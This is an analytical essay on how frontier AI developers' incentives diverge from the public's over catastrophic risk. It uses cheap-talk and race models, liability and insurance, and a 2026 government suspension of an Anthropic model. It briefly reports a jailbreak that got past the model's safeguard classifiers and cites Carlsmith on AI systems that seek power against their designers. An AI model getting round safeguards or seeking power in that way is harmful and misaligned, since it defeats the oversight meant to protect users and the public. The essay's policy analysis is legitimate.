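# Where frontier AI developers' interests in avoiding catastrophe diverge from the public's

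## Why a speaker's interests limit what its statements can tell

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They know more than anyone outside the companies about what those systems can do, how they failed in testing and how well their safeguards hold. Governments and the public have to decide how much freedom to give these companies, and they depend on the companies for much of the information they need. How far they can trust that information depends on how closely the companies' interests match the public's. This matters most when the possible harm is a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a society or larger, up to human extinction.

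A dispute from June 2026 shows the problem. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model it said it had "made safe for general use". The company acknowledged that the model's hacking skills could do serious damage without safeguards, so it had added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to an older model. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a paid search for a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across the board. They had found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test.

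Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own staff. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of network defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side of the dispute. In it, Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no details, but that officials had apparently learned of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argues that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that Fable with its safeguards carried risks comparable to those of models already in use. The company complied but disagreed with the order, and added that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments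 under a fair and transparent statutory process.

The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that OpenAI said the same day that only administration-approved customers would get its new GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

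So the government had to choose between a total ban, free release, and several options in between, and the party best placed to advise it had a product to sell.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds no one, and it cannot be checked at the time. Anthropic's launch claim was partly cheap talk. The government could ask the outside testers what they had found, but it had no comparable way to check the company's disputed judgement that the remaining risk was small enough.

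### A model of biased advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things. A sender who knows something speaks to a receiver, who then decides. Here the sender is the developer and the receiver is the public, or the government acting for it.

Let the danger of a new system be a number *t* between 0 and 1. The developer knows *t*, but the public regards every value as equally likely (a uniform distribution). The developer sends whatever message it likes, and the public then chooses a level of restraint *y*, where 0 is unrestricted release and 1 is a complete ban. The public wants *y* to equal *t*, while the developer wants it to equal *t* − *b*, so *b* is the gap between the levels they prefer. Each side loses the square of the distance between *y* and the level it wanted, so one large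 miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

The number *b* is the bias, the gap between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver would want if it knew what the sender knows. Both sides still agree that a more dangerous system calls for more restraint, but they differ by a fixed amount on how much.

The scale measures danger by how much restraint a fully informed public would choose, so a danger of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of catastrophe. Measuring danger this way allows a single number to represent several separate risks.

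The public can't rely on the developer to report *t* exactly, because if the public believed its reports, the developer would gain by understating the danger. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the true danger is 0.6. The developer wants restraint of 0.5, and it can get that from a trusting public by reporting 0.5. But the public knows about the bias, so it learns to add 0.1 to every report. The developer then reports 0.4, the public adds 0.2, the developer reports 0.3, and so on. Whatever correction the public settles on, the developer does better by understating the danger a little more, so exact figures lose their meaning. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, an adviser who likes to intervene in conflicts won't tell the president so, and will instead say that this particular conflict is very serious.

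The public can sometimes rely on a developer's vague messages when it can't rely on exact ones. Suppose the developer can say only "low" or "high", and both sides at first take the dividing line to be 0.5. If the developer says "low", the public knows only that the danger is between 0 and 0.5, so its best choice of restraint is the midpoint, 0.25. If the developer says "high", the public chooses 0.75. A developer whose system has a danger of 0.55 should say "high", but it wants restraint of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it says "low". Any developer whose system has a danger between 0.5 and 0.6 will do the same.

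The public notices that "low" now covers everything up to 0.6 and tightens its responses to 0.3 and 0.8. Developers with dangers up to 0.65 then prefer to say "low" as well. The line rises to 0.675, then 0.6875, in steps that halve each time, and settles at 0.7. At that point the public responds to "low" with restraint of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. A developer whose danger is exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Developers below the line prefer to say "low" and those above it "high", so the messages keep their meaning. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour while the other's stays the same.

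A developer with a danger of 0.8 wants restraint of 0.7. Saying "high" would lead to 0.15 more restraint than it wants, but saying "low" would lead to restraint of only 0.35, half of what it thinks wise. The developer has no smaller lie available, and this one would be bad for it too, so it is honest only because of the interest that the two sides share.

### How many messages survive

The same reasoning extends to three or more messages. If any dividing line sits at danger *t*, with a band of length *A* below it and a band of length *B* above it, the public responds with the bands' midpoints, *t* − *A*/2 and *t* + *B*/2. A developer exactly on the line must find the two responses equally good, so the restraint it wants, *t* − *b*, must lie halfway between them, at *t* + (*B* − *A*)/4. That gives *A* − *B* = 4*b*, so each band is shorter than the one below it by four times the bias.

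With *N* messages, call the length of the top band ℓ. The bands are then ℓ, ℓ + 4*b*, ℓ + 8*b* and so on down the scale, and since they have to fill the whole range from 0 to 1,

*N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

The top band must have positive length, so *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. Cheap talk can support at most the largest *N* that passes this test. At a bias of 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which passes, and three give 1.2, which fails. At a bias of 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, which fails, so every developer sends the same message whatever the danger, and that message carries no information. This happens because the creeping line moves from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, and doesn't stop until "low" covers everything.

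| Bias *b* | Distinct messages | Dangers at which one message gives way to the next | Share of the public's expected loss that the messages remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The last column compares the public's average loss with the loss it would have if it heard nothing and always chose 0.5. A small bias does little harm, but by the time the bias reaches 0.2, most of the value of listening is gone, even though the developer can still send two distinct messages.

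The bands are also unequal in width. When the developer wants less restraint than the public does, its warnings are more precise than its reassurances. At a bias of 0.1, "low" leaves the danger anywhere in a range of 0.7, while "high" narrows it to a range of 0.3. At 0.2, a developer says "high" only when the danger is above 0.9, and the public should then take it very seriously. The pattern reverses if the sender wants more action than the receiver does. The MIT lecture uses this setup, so its dividing line for two messages is at 1/2 − 2*b*, or 0.3 for a bias of 0.1. A listener therefore needs to know the direction of a developer's bias to tell whether to discount its reassurances or its warnings.

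The biased developer doesn't gain from this on average. A public that understands the messages sets restraint at the average danger for each band, so its average restraint over all cases is 0.5, the same level it would have chosen without any messages. The developer can't shift that average, and the decisions it gets are cruder, sometimes stricter than it wants and sometimes laxer. Judged before it learns the danger, the developer would be better off if more messages were credible. Crawford and Sobel prove this for a wider class of cases than the one worked here, and show that if both sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better the closer their preferences are.

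The rule gives only an upper limit on how much the developer's statements can tell the public. There is always an equilibrium in which the public ignores everything the developer says and the developer, knowing this, says nothing informative. A small bias therefore makes useful communication possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these banded equilibria exist, gave a counterexample and supplied a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

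According to the review of laboratory experiments in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026), human senders convey less as interests diverge, but often more than the model's most informative equilibrium allows. The paper's own experiment put language models in the sender's place. Most of their messages gave the true state plus the bias, a constant exaggeration that any receiver who knows the bias can subtract, so they too conveyed more than the equilibrium allows. It is doubtful that a company with lawyers, investors and a launch date would exaggerate so predictably, but the finding is a reason to read the table as the amount of information that incentives alone will support. Habit, conscience or fear for a reputation may lead a speaker to reveal more.

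The model also assumes that the public knows *b* exactly, which is harder to relax in this setting. Nobody has published a value for *b* for Anthropic or OpenAI, and a listener who guesses it wrong will misread even a perfectly consistent sender.

### Acceptable risk, and what a bias does not require

A difference over restraint often comes from a difference over how much risk is worth running. Suppose an actor must either proceed with a system or hold back. Let *p* be the probability that proceeding ends in catastrophe. Let *G* be what the actor gains if it proceeds and all goes well, and *L* what it loses in a catastrophe, both measured against holding back. Proceeding is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and this is positive as long as *p* is below

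*p*\* = *G*/(*G* + *L*).

This is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the actor would still rather proceed. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good has a *p*\* of 1%. If the ratio is 9 to 1, *p*\* is 10%. Doubling both *G* and *L* leaves *p*\* unchanged because it depends only on their ratio. Both are measured against what would happen if the actor held back, so they differ depending on whether a rival would release much the same system a month later or nobody would.

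Two actors can agree on every fact, including *p*, and still disagree about whether to go ahead if *p* falls between their thresholds, *p*\*. In a choice with only two options, a bias is a difference in thresholds. A chief executive may dread a catastrophe as much as anyone and still have a higher threshold than the public, if a safe launch would benefit him more.

Information can be lost without anyone lying. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.1, a developer whose system has a danger of 0.65 says "low". The public knows that "low" covers anything up to 0.7 and responds accordingly, so nobody is deceived. When a student at the MIT lecture suggested that the sender would be lying part of the time, the lecturer replied, "I wouldn't say the sender is lying." The information is lost because the public would not have believed a more precise message.

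Critics of the industry sometimes accept that developers are sincere but still object to their commercial interests. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thought many of the views on AI safety were "very genuinely held", but argued that commercial considerations were a major factor. The suspicion in that article is the opposite of the one in the Fable dispute. Large American developers are calling for tighter rules just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their lead. In either case, evidence that the speaker is sincere does not settle the matter, because the model's payoffs do not include sincerity. Sincerity would matter in a different way if commercial pressure had distorted the developer's own estimate of the danger. The model assumes that the sender knows *t*, and a developer that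 had convinced itself of a wrong figure would mislead even a public whose interests it fully shared.

People disagree about how large the bias is for frontier developers, and three views are common. The first is that it must be small, because the developers' leaders would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. The second is that competition still makes developers' interests diverge from the public's, since a company that holds back gives up the rewards of winning and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build. The third is that a careful developer serves the public by taking part, because the frontier would otherwise belong to less careful companies.

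## The case that developers share the public's interest in survival

If an AI system killed everyone, its builders would die too, along with their families and investors. The first of the three views starts from this fact. On this view, a developer's chief executive has as much reason as anyone to avoid extinction and knows more than almost anyone about how near it is, so the public can largely believe both his warnings and his reassurances.

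The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page lists the heads of three frontier developers among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May 2023 that scientists and heads of major labs had signed it. Amodei went further on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), he wrote that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

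Signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI committed the executives to nothing, but it is some evidence that they regard extinction as a real possibility and a terrible one. The statement gives no probability and no limit on acceptable risk, so an executive who would stop at a 1% chance of extinction and another who would stop at 20% could both have signed it.

### Barnett and Shulman on who gains and who loses

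Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, defended the shared-survival view in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He was responding to Sharpe (2025). *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* argued against rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every field. Sharpe saw a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think it mad to race ahead without safety guarantees, but nobody wants to be cautious while others press on.

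Barnett disagreed, arguing that a lab can't pass extinction on to outsiders the way a factory can dump its waste in a river and leave other people to live with it. The main benefits of AI, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach nearly everyone, whichever lab came first. A catastrophic failure would wipe out billions of dollars in company equity, and the labs' founders and staff live in the "blast radius" like everyone else. Each lab's private calculation therefore "already contains a big slice of the social calculus". In Barnett's view, labs appear to race because they disagree about how much growth matters and how fast the risk rises, and each follows the policy that seems best by its own estimates.

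Barnett took his framework from the economist Chad Jones, who imagines a planner weighing faster growth for society against a one-off chance of extinction. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci point out in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that Jones takes society's collective standpoint and leaves out strategy. With only one decision-maker, private and social interests cannot differ. Barnett therefore has to show separately that a lab's gains and losses resemble the planner's, and for the gains he relies on the claim that everyone shares them.

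Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, argued against that claim. He wrote that leaders such as Elon Musk fear what rivals would do with AGI, and that a company whose models are months behind may sell access at a loss while its competitors earn 50% margins. He imagined a leader reasoning that "if AI wipes out humanity I'm just as dead either way", that the competition is at least as dangerous, and that only those who move fast will control AGI. Such a leader accepts a little more risk of disaster for a better chance of winning.

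Barnett replied that Musk is unusual. Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft looked to him like conventional chief executives, who want profits and market share but wouldn't accept a much higher chance of dying to get them. He granted that competition leads labs to take more risk than they otherwise would. But he also pointed to pressures that slow AI development, such as export controls, where the whole world loses out from slower progress while a few politicians take the credit. He doubted that the best pace for society was meaningfully slower than the actual one.

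Shulman thought most AI companies would not want a permanent ban even without competition, because they expect AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. He thought most leaders who believe they may build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing as they approached it, but that competition denies them that time. In his view, the harm from competition is this lost testing time, which could still matter a great deal if it came just before the most dangerous systems.

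Barnett suggested a test. If labs wanted collective restraint and only competition kept them going, they would lobby to slow everyone down while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus, its formal offer document for investors, and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would slow the frontier only together with the rest of the industry. That is close to the behaviour Barnett said he would expect if he were wrong. But Anthropic is only one company, and a blog post is a much smaller step than a lobbying campaign. Critics also accuse it of "doom marketing",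 or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

### The same loss with a larger gain

Even if Barnett is right that executives and the public would lose equally, the highest risk each would accept can still differ, because that threshold, *p*\* = *G*/(*G* + *L*), depends on the gain as well as the loss.

A member of the public who would lose 99 in a catastrophe and gain 1 from a safe launch has a threshold of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The chief executive would also lose 99, but he would gain 10, because his company being first brings him 9 on top of the 1 that everybody gets. His threshold is 10/(10 + 99), about 9.2%. The extra 9 is the private value of winning, meaning the money, power, standing or influence that a developer gains by being first and that the public does not share.

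If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the launch is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 99 = 4.55 to him and 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 to her. He wants to launch, and she would forbid it if she could.

A defender of the shared-survival view can answer that 99 is far too low a figure for losing one's life and family. Raising it does bring the thresholds closer together.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Threshold with a gain of 1 | Threshold with a gain of 10 | Gap in percentage points |
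|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.89 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |

In every row, the executive tolerates roughly ten times the risk the public does. But in the last row they disagree only about risks between 0.01% and 0.1%, and both would refuse anything larger. If executives value survival as highly as that row assumes, the shared-survival view is right for most practical purposes.

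The defender can also dispute the figure of 10. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. That averages about $21 billion each, and a second $21 billion would change their lives very little, though power and a place in history may not lose their appeal so quickly.

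Some executives, however, keep building at risks far above 0.1%. Shulman named Musk and Amodei among people who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more. If so, either they would not lose thousands of times more in a catastrophe than they gain by building, or they believe that holding back would barely reduce the danger because someone else would go ahead. An executive could believe the latter and still greatly fear death.

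Staff at one company can also reach different conclusions about a danger they all share. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Others stayed and kept building, perhaps because they thought the danger was smaller, were willing to accept more risk or had more faith in their own company.

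Fear of death also restrains people only if they believe in the danger. Shulman thought that most heads of the largest technology companies didn't believe in AGI at all and saw developing AI as an ordinary business decision. If he was right, conventional executives are less reassuring than Barnett suggested, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero has no reason to slow down to avoid it.

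### Why private caution can fall short of the public's

The executive in the example counts his own death and perhaps his family's. Someone deciding for all 8.2 billion people alive would weigh 8.2 billion losses of 99 against 8.2 billion gains of 1, and the executive's extra 9 would be negligible. The threshold for society therefore stays at 1%. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker. In an extinction, almost all the harm is an externality, even though the decision-maker also dies.

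The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the same point about AI systems that might seek power against their designers' wishes. An actor can have good reasons of its own to deploy such a system even though society should expect to be worse off, because the actor gets the profit and power while the harm is spread over everyone. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, but he notes that a developer could be among the first victims of its own system, whereas emitters suffer little and late from their own emissions.

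That difference matters less if each decision adds only a little risk. A hundred releases that each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe together carry a chance of about 9.5%, although no developer has to accept more than 0.1% at a time. Carlsmith also observes that people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, military victory and scientific discovery. But he does not conclude that developers must behave recklessly. Drug companies also compete to be first, and he suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have kept their safety standards up.

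Extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. Someone who cares about those people will consider extinction a greater loss than someone who cares only about the living, and an executive's fear for his own life gives him no reason to consider that additional loss.

### Catastrophes that a company's leaders would survive

The argument that developers share the public's interest in survival is strongest for extinction, but most catastrophes would leave a company's leaders alive. An engineered disease could kill millions of people, or a cyberattack could black out a country for weeks, without physically harming the executives who released the model involved. Their losses would then depend mainly on markets and the law.

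Under limited liability, victims can claim a company's assets but ordinarily not its shareholders' personal wealth, so shareholders lose at most the value of their shares. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed a consequence he called the judgment-proof problem. People who could not pay in full for the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in dangerous activities. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover harm that their victims would otherwise bear.

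A catastrophe could cost more than a frontier developer is worth. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Suppose a company of this size has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $15 billion. It doesn't bear the other $35 billion, which is 70% of the expected harm. That share doesn't depend on the probability, but it grows with the damage, reaching 97% at $50 trillion.

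A safeguard that cost $20 billion and removed the risk entirely would leave society $30 billion ahead. It would save the company only $15 billion, so on financial grounds the company would decline it, even if its managers had judged the danger perfectly.

Victims would probably recover much less than $1.5 trillion. A company's market value consists largely of expected future profits, which would shrink after a disaster. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, and The Korea Times reported that it then raised over $107 billion. Together that is less than 5% of the $5 trillion in damage, and suppliers of computing capacity would have claims on the same money. But deterrence depends more on how much the owners lose than on how much the victims receive, and a collapse in the share price hurts the owners even if nobody is compensated. The founders would lose their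 stakes of nearly $150 billion, a painful loss but only 3% of the damage.

A company that pays for only part of the harm it causes does not always take too much risk, because it may also capture only part of the benefit it creates. Choi and colleagues model a single company deciding when to release a system that may turn out to be unsafe. The company earns a profit, its customers get some value beyond the price they pay (consumer surplus), and it pays for only part of any harm. Its incentives match society's if and only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumer surplus to profit.

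In the example, the company pays for $1.5 trillion of harm and avoids paying for $3.5 trillion, about 2.3 times as much. If its customers gain about $2.30 for every dollar of its profit, the company counts 30% of both the losses and the gains, so its *p*\* is the same as society's. This argument supports Barnett's position better than the one from equity because it works even when the company avoids paying for most of the harm. It gets harder to sustain as disasters get bigger. For a $50 trillion disaster, customers would have to gain about $32 for every dollar of profit.

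### Insurance

Insurance could in principle make a company pay for a disaster in advance. An insurer with its own money at stake charges more for a riskier system, and can refuse to cover a company whose safeguards it doesn't trust. In the example, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $50 billion. The company expects to lose only $15 billion without insurance, so it won't buy full cover unless the law requires it.

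Even if the law required developers to carry insurance against an AI catastrophe, there may be no insurer able to sell it. In its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It called the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all, which would expose it to significant uninsured losses. Anthropic also told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

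Investors can sue a company over a danger that its prospectus left out, so its lawyers have reason to include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The warning about insurance deserves more weight than a routine entry because insurers' actions support it. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI from general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

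OpenAI also had trouble getting insurance. In October 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay for $6 of every $100,000 in losses from a $5 trillion disaster. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside some of its investors' money for claims. Self-insurance may help it pay ordinary settlements, but it doesn't reduce the judgment-proof problem, because the company still can't pay more than its assets.

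Insurers may be better able to cover smaller accidents. Bloomberg Law suggests that policies could cover unauthorised transactions by an AI agent, or a cyberattack that spreads through a shared supplier. National Law Review expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with broad exclusions first and dedicated policies later. Such a market would give developers much more reason to prevent the accidents it covers than the catastrophes it excludes.

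### Reputation, regulation and criminal law

An accident can badly hurt a company before any court rules. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost the manufacturer about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it could lose customers and revenue if its models were misused harmfully, and that managing safety badly would damage its brand. A developer that depends on the trust of banks and hospitals has good commercial reasons to avoid even modest failures.

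For the largest disasters, however, reputational damage and liability threaten the same assets. If customers leave and the shares become worthless, a court has little left to take. The owners in the example lose $1.5 trillion either way, so adding reputational damage to liability does not make them bear the other $3.5 trillion.

Regulators can act before any harm occurs, and their power does not depend on whether the company could pay for a disaster. The US government's June 2026 order kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, although no catastrophe had happened. But regulators rely on what developers tell them, so bias in developers' statements weakens regulation, which is one of the main tools for correcting that bias.

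Criminal law can punish people whom limited liability protects, since a company can't serve a prison sentence for its executive. But prosecutors usually have to prove that the executive knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it, which is hard when experts disagree and he can point to a long list of tests. The threat of prosecution may also make developers less candid. A written warning to colleagues or the public is evidence that its author knew of the danger, so heavy penalties for ignoring known dangers give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise silence.

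Recent liability proposals mostly make it easier to sue. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to allow product liability claims over AI systems in federal court. Such rules make a company more likely to pay for harms it can afford, but victims still can't collect more than the company has.

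The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around that limit. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller incidents in which the company had also risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. If the company in the example has a 10% chance of a minor incident that shows the same flaw, punitive damages of $350 billion for that incident would add $35 billion to its expected costs. That equals the amount it now escapes, and a company worth $1.5 trillion could survive the charge. Judges may well refuse to impose it, because the incident may have done only a few million dollars of damage and the charge would rest on an estimate of a disaster that never happened. But such a charge could also apply to the risk of extinction, for which no court could award damages afterwards.

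## The case that competition separates developers from the public

The second of the three views is that someone who fears extinction may still build the systems that could cause it, if other people will build them anyway and the first to finish stands to gain a great deal. This view rests on two claims: winning is worth much more to a developer than to the public, and holding back makes a developer hardly any safer.

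### What winning is worth

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 put a dollar value on part of what developers compete for. The seven founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each founder had just over 240 million shares, including options, and sold about 1.4% of them in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Trading opened at $111.50, so each founder's remaining holding gained nearly $7 billion on paper.

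OpenAI's leaders also have a lot at stake. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that his share of the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That is about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. He was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused him and Sam Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission as a non-profit. Musk's lawyer brought up a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026) quotes his reply that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission". He had received the stake in 2018, when OpenAI's commercial success was uncertain.

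Musk lost the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't show how much the money influenced Brockman. His answer doesn't settle that either, even if it is entirely true, because $30 billion can affect a decision when it is only a secondary motive.

These fortunes probably overstate the private value of winning. Anthropic's founders made theirs without winning the market, which they share with OpenAI and Google. The value of winning is the difference between coming first and coming second or third. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think this difference is large in AI, where a small lead can grow. Users' prompts and corrections improve a model, which then attracts more users. A company with the best internal model can use it to write the code for the next one. And customers who have built their work around one company's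 assistant find it hard to switch.

Winning also brings power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a company controlled by the seven founders will cast 50.1% of the votes on matters put to Anthropic's shareholders. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, which limits what the founders can do with those votes. Musk, who launched xAI, had an estimated $657 billion by May 2026, according to the Daily Tribune. More money could hardly change how he lives, so he seems more likely to be competing for influence over the technology.

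However, the Anthropic founders have pledged 80% of their equity in the company to charity. The chief executive in the earlier example gained an extra 9 because his company came first. If he gave away 80% of that gain and got nothing personally from the donation, the 9 would shrink to 1.8, and his acceptable-risk threshold would fall from about 9.2% to 2.75%, much closer to the public's 1%.

But 80% of the founders' stakes is almost $120 billion, and deciding which causes receive that much money is also a form of influence. Giving away shares also doesn't always mean giving up the votes. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, a type of charitable giving account.

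### When the shared loss cancels out

In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of how such a prize can erode safety. As Emery, Park and Trager describe it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each team starts with some level of capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins and builds the technology, and the chance of a disaster depends only on how much safety that team chose.

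Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8, while its rival has a capability of 0.5 and hates losing as much as it hates a disaster. The rival then has no reason to take any safety precautions. The leader can raise its safety level to just under 0.3 and still win, which leaves a chance of disaster slightly above 70%. If the rival's capability were 0.75, the leader would have to keep its safety level below 0.05 to win, and the chance of disaster would exceed 95%.

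In that model, a team that dreads disaster more will give up less safety in order to win. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, reaches a bleaker result, in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, *D* the loss each player suffers if it isn't, *I* the leader's cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the follower. On average, the two players receive:

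Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe hits the follower as hard as the leader. When a player compares leading with following, it therefore cancels out. Leading is better whenever the prize is above

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π),

and *D* appears nowhere in that expression. But leading is better than having nobody deploy at all only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires a prize above

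(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

Suppose second place is worth nothing, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe costs each player 100. Players start racing when the prize reaches 1/0.8 = 1.25, but the leader expects a net gain only when it exceeds (1 + 20)/0.8 = 26.25. With a prize of 10, the leader expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13 and the follower expects −20. Each player would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

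The width of this region is the second threshold minus the first, or 25 here. A worse catastrophe makes it wider. If the loss doubles to 200, racing still starts at a prize of 1.25, but it isn't worthwhile until the prize reaches 51.25. Tan's proof has a sign error because it subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, but his conclusion that the region grows with the loss is correct.

He also calculates when deployment would benefit the two players jointly. A planner acting for both would count the catastrophe twice, so the prize would have to exceed (1 + 40)/0.8 = 51.25. Even that threshold is too low for the public, because it leaves out everyone who isn't in the race.

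### If the rival might hold back

Tan's players are states, mainly the United States and China, and he assumes that they are already racing. His whole argument depends on the premise that waiting gives a state no protection, because its rival will deploy anyway.

A small extension of Tan's equations, which isn't in his paper, shows how much. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys if the first player holds back. Otherwise nobody deploys and both players get zero. With no prize for second place, holding back now costs only *q*(1 − π)*D* on average, so deploying first is better when the prize is above

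(*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*) / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize at which racing starts, if the loss is 100 | Prize at which racing starts, if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 251.25 |

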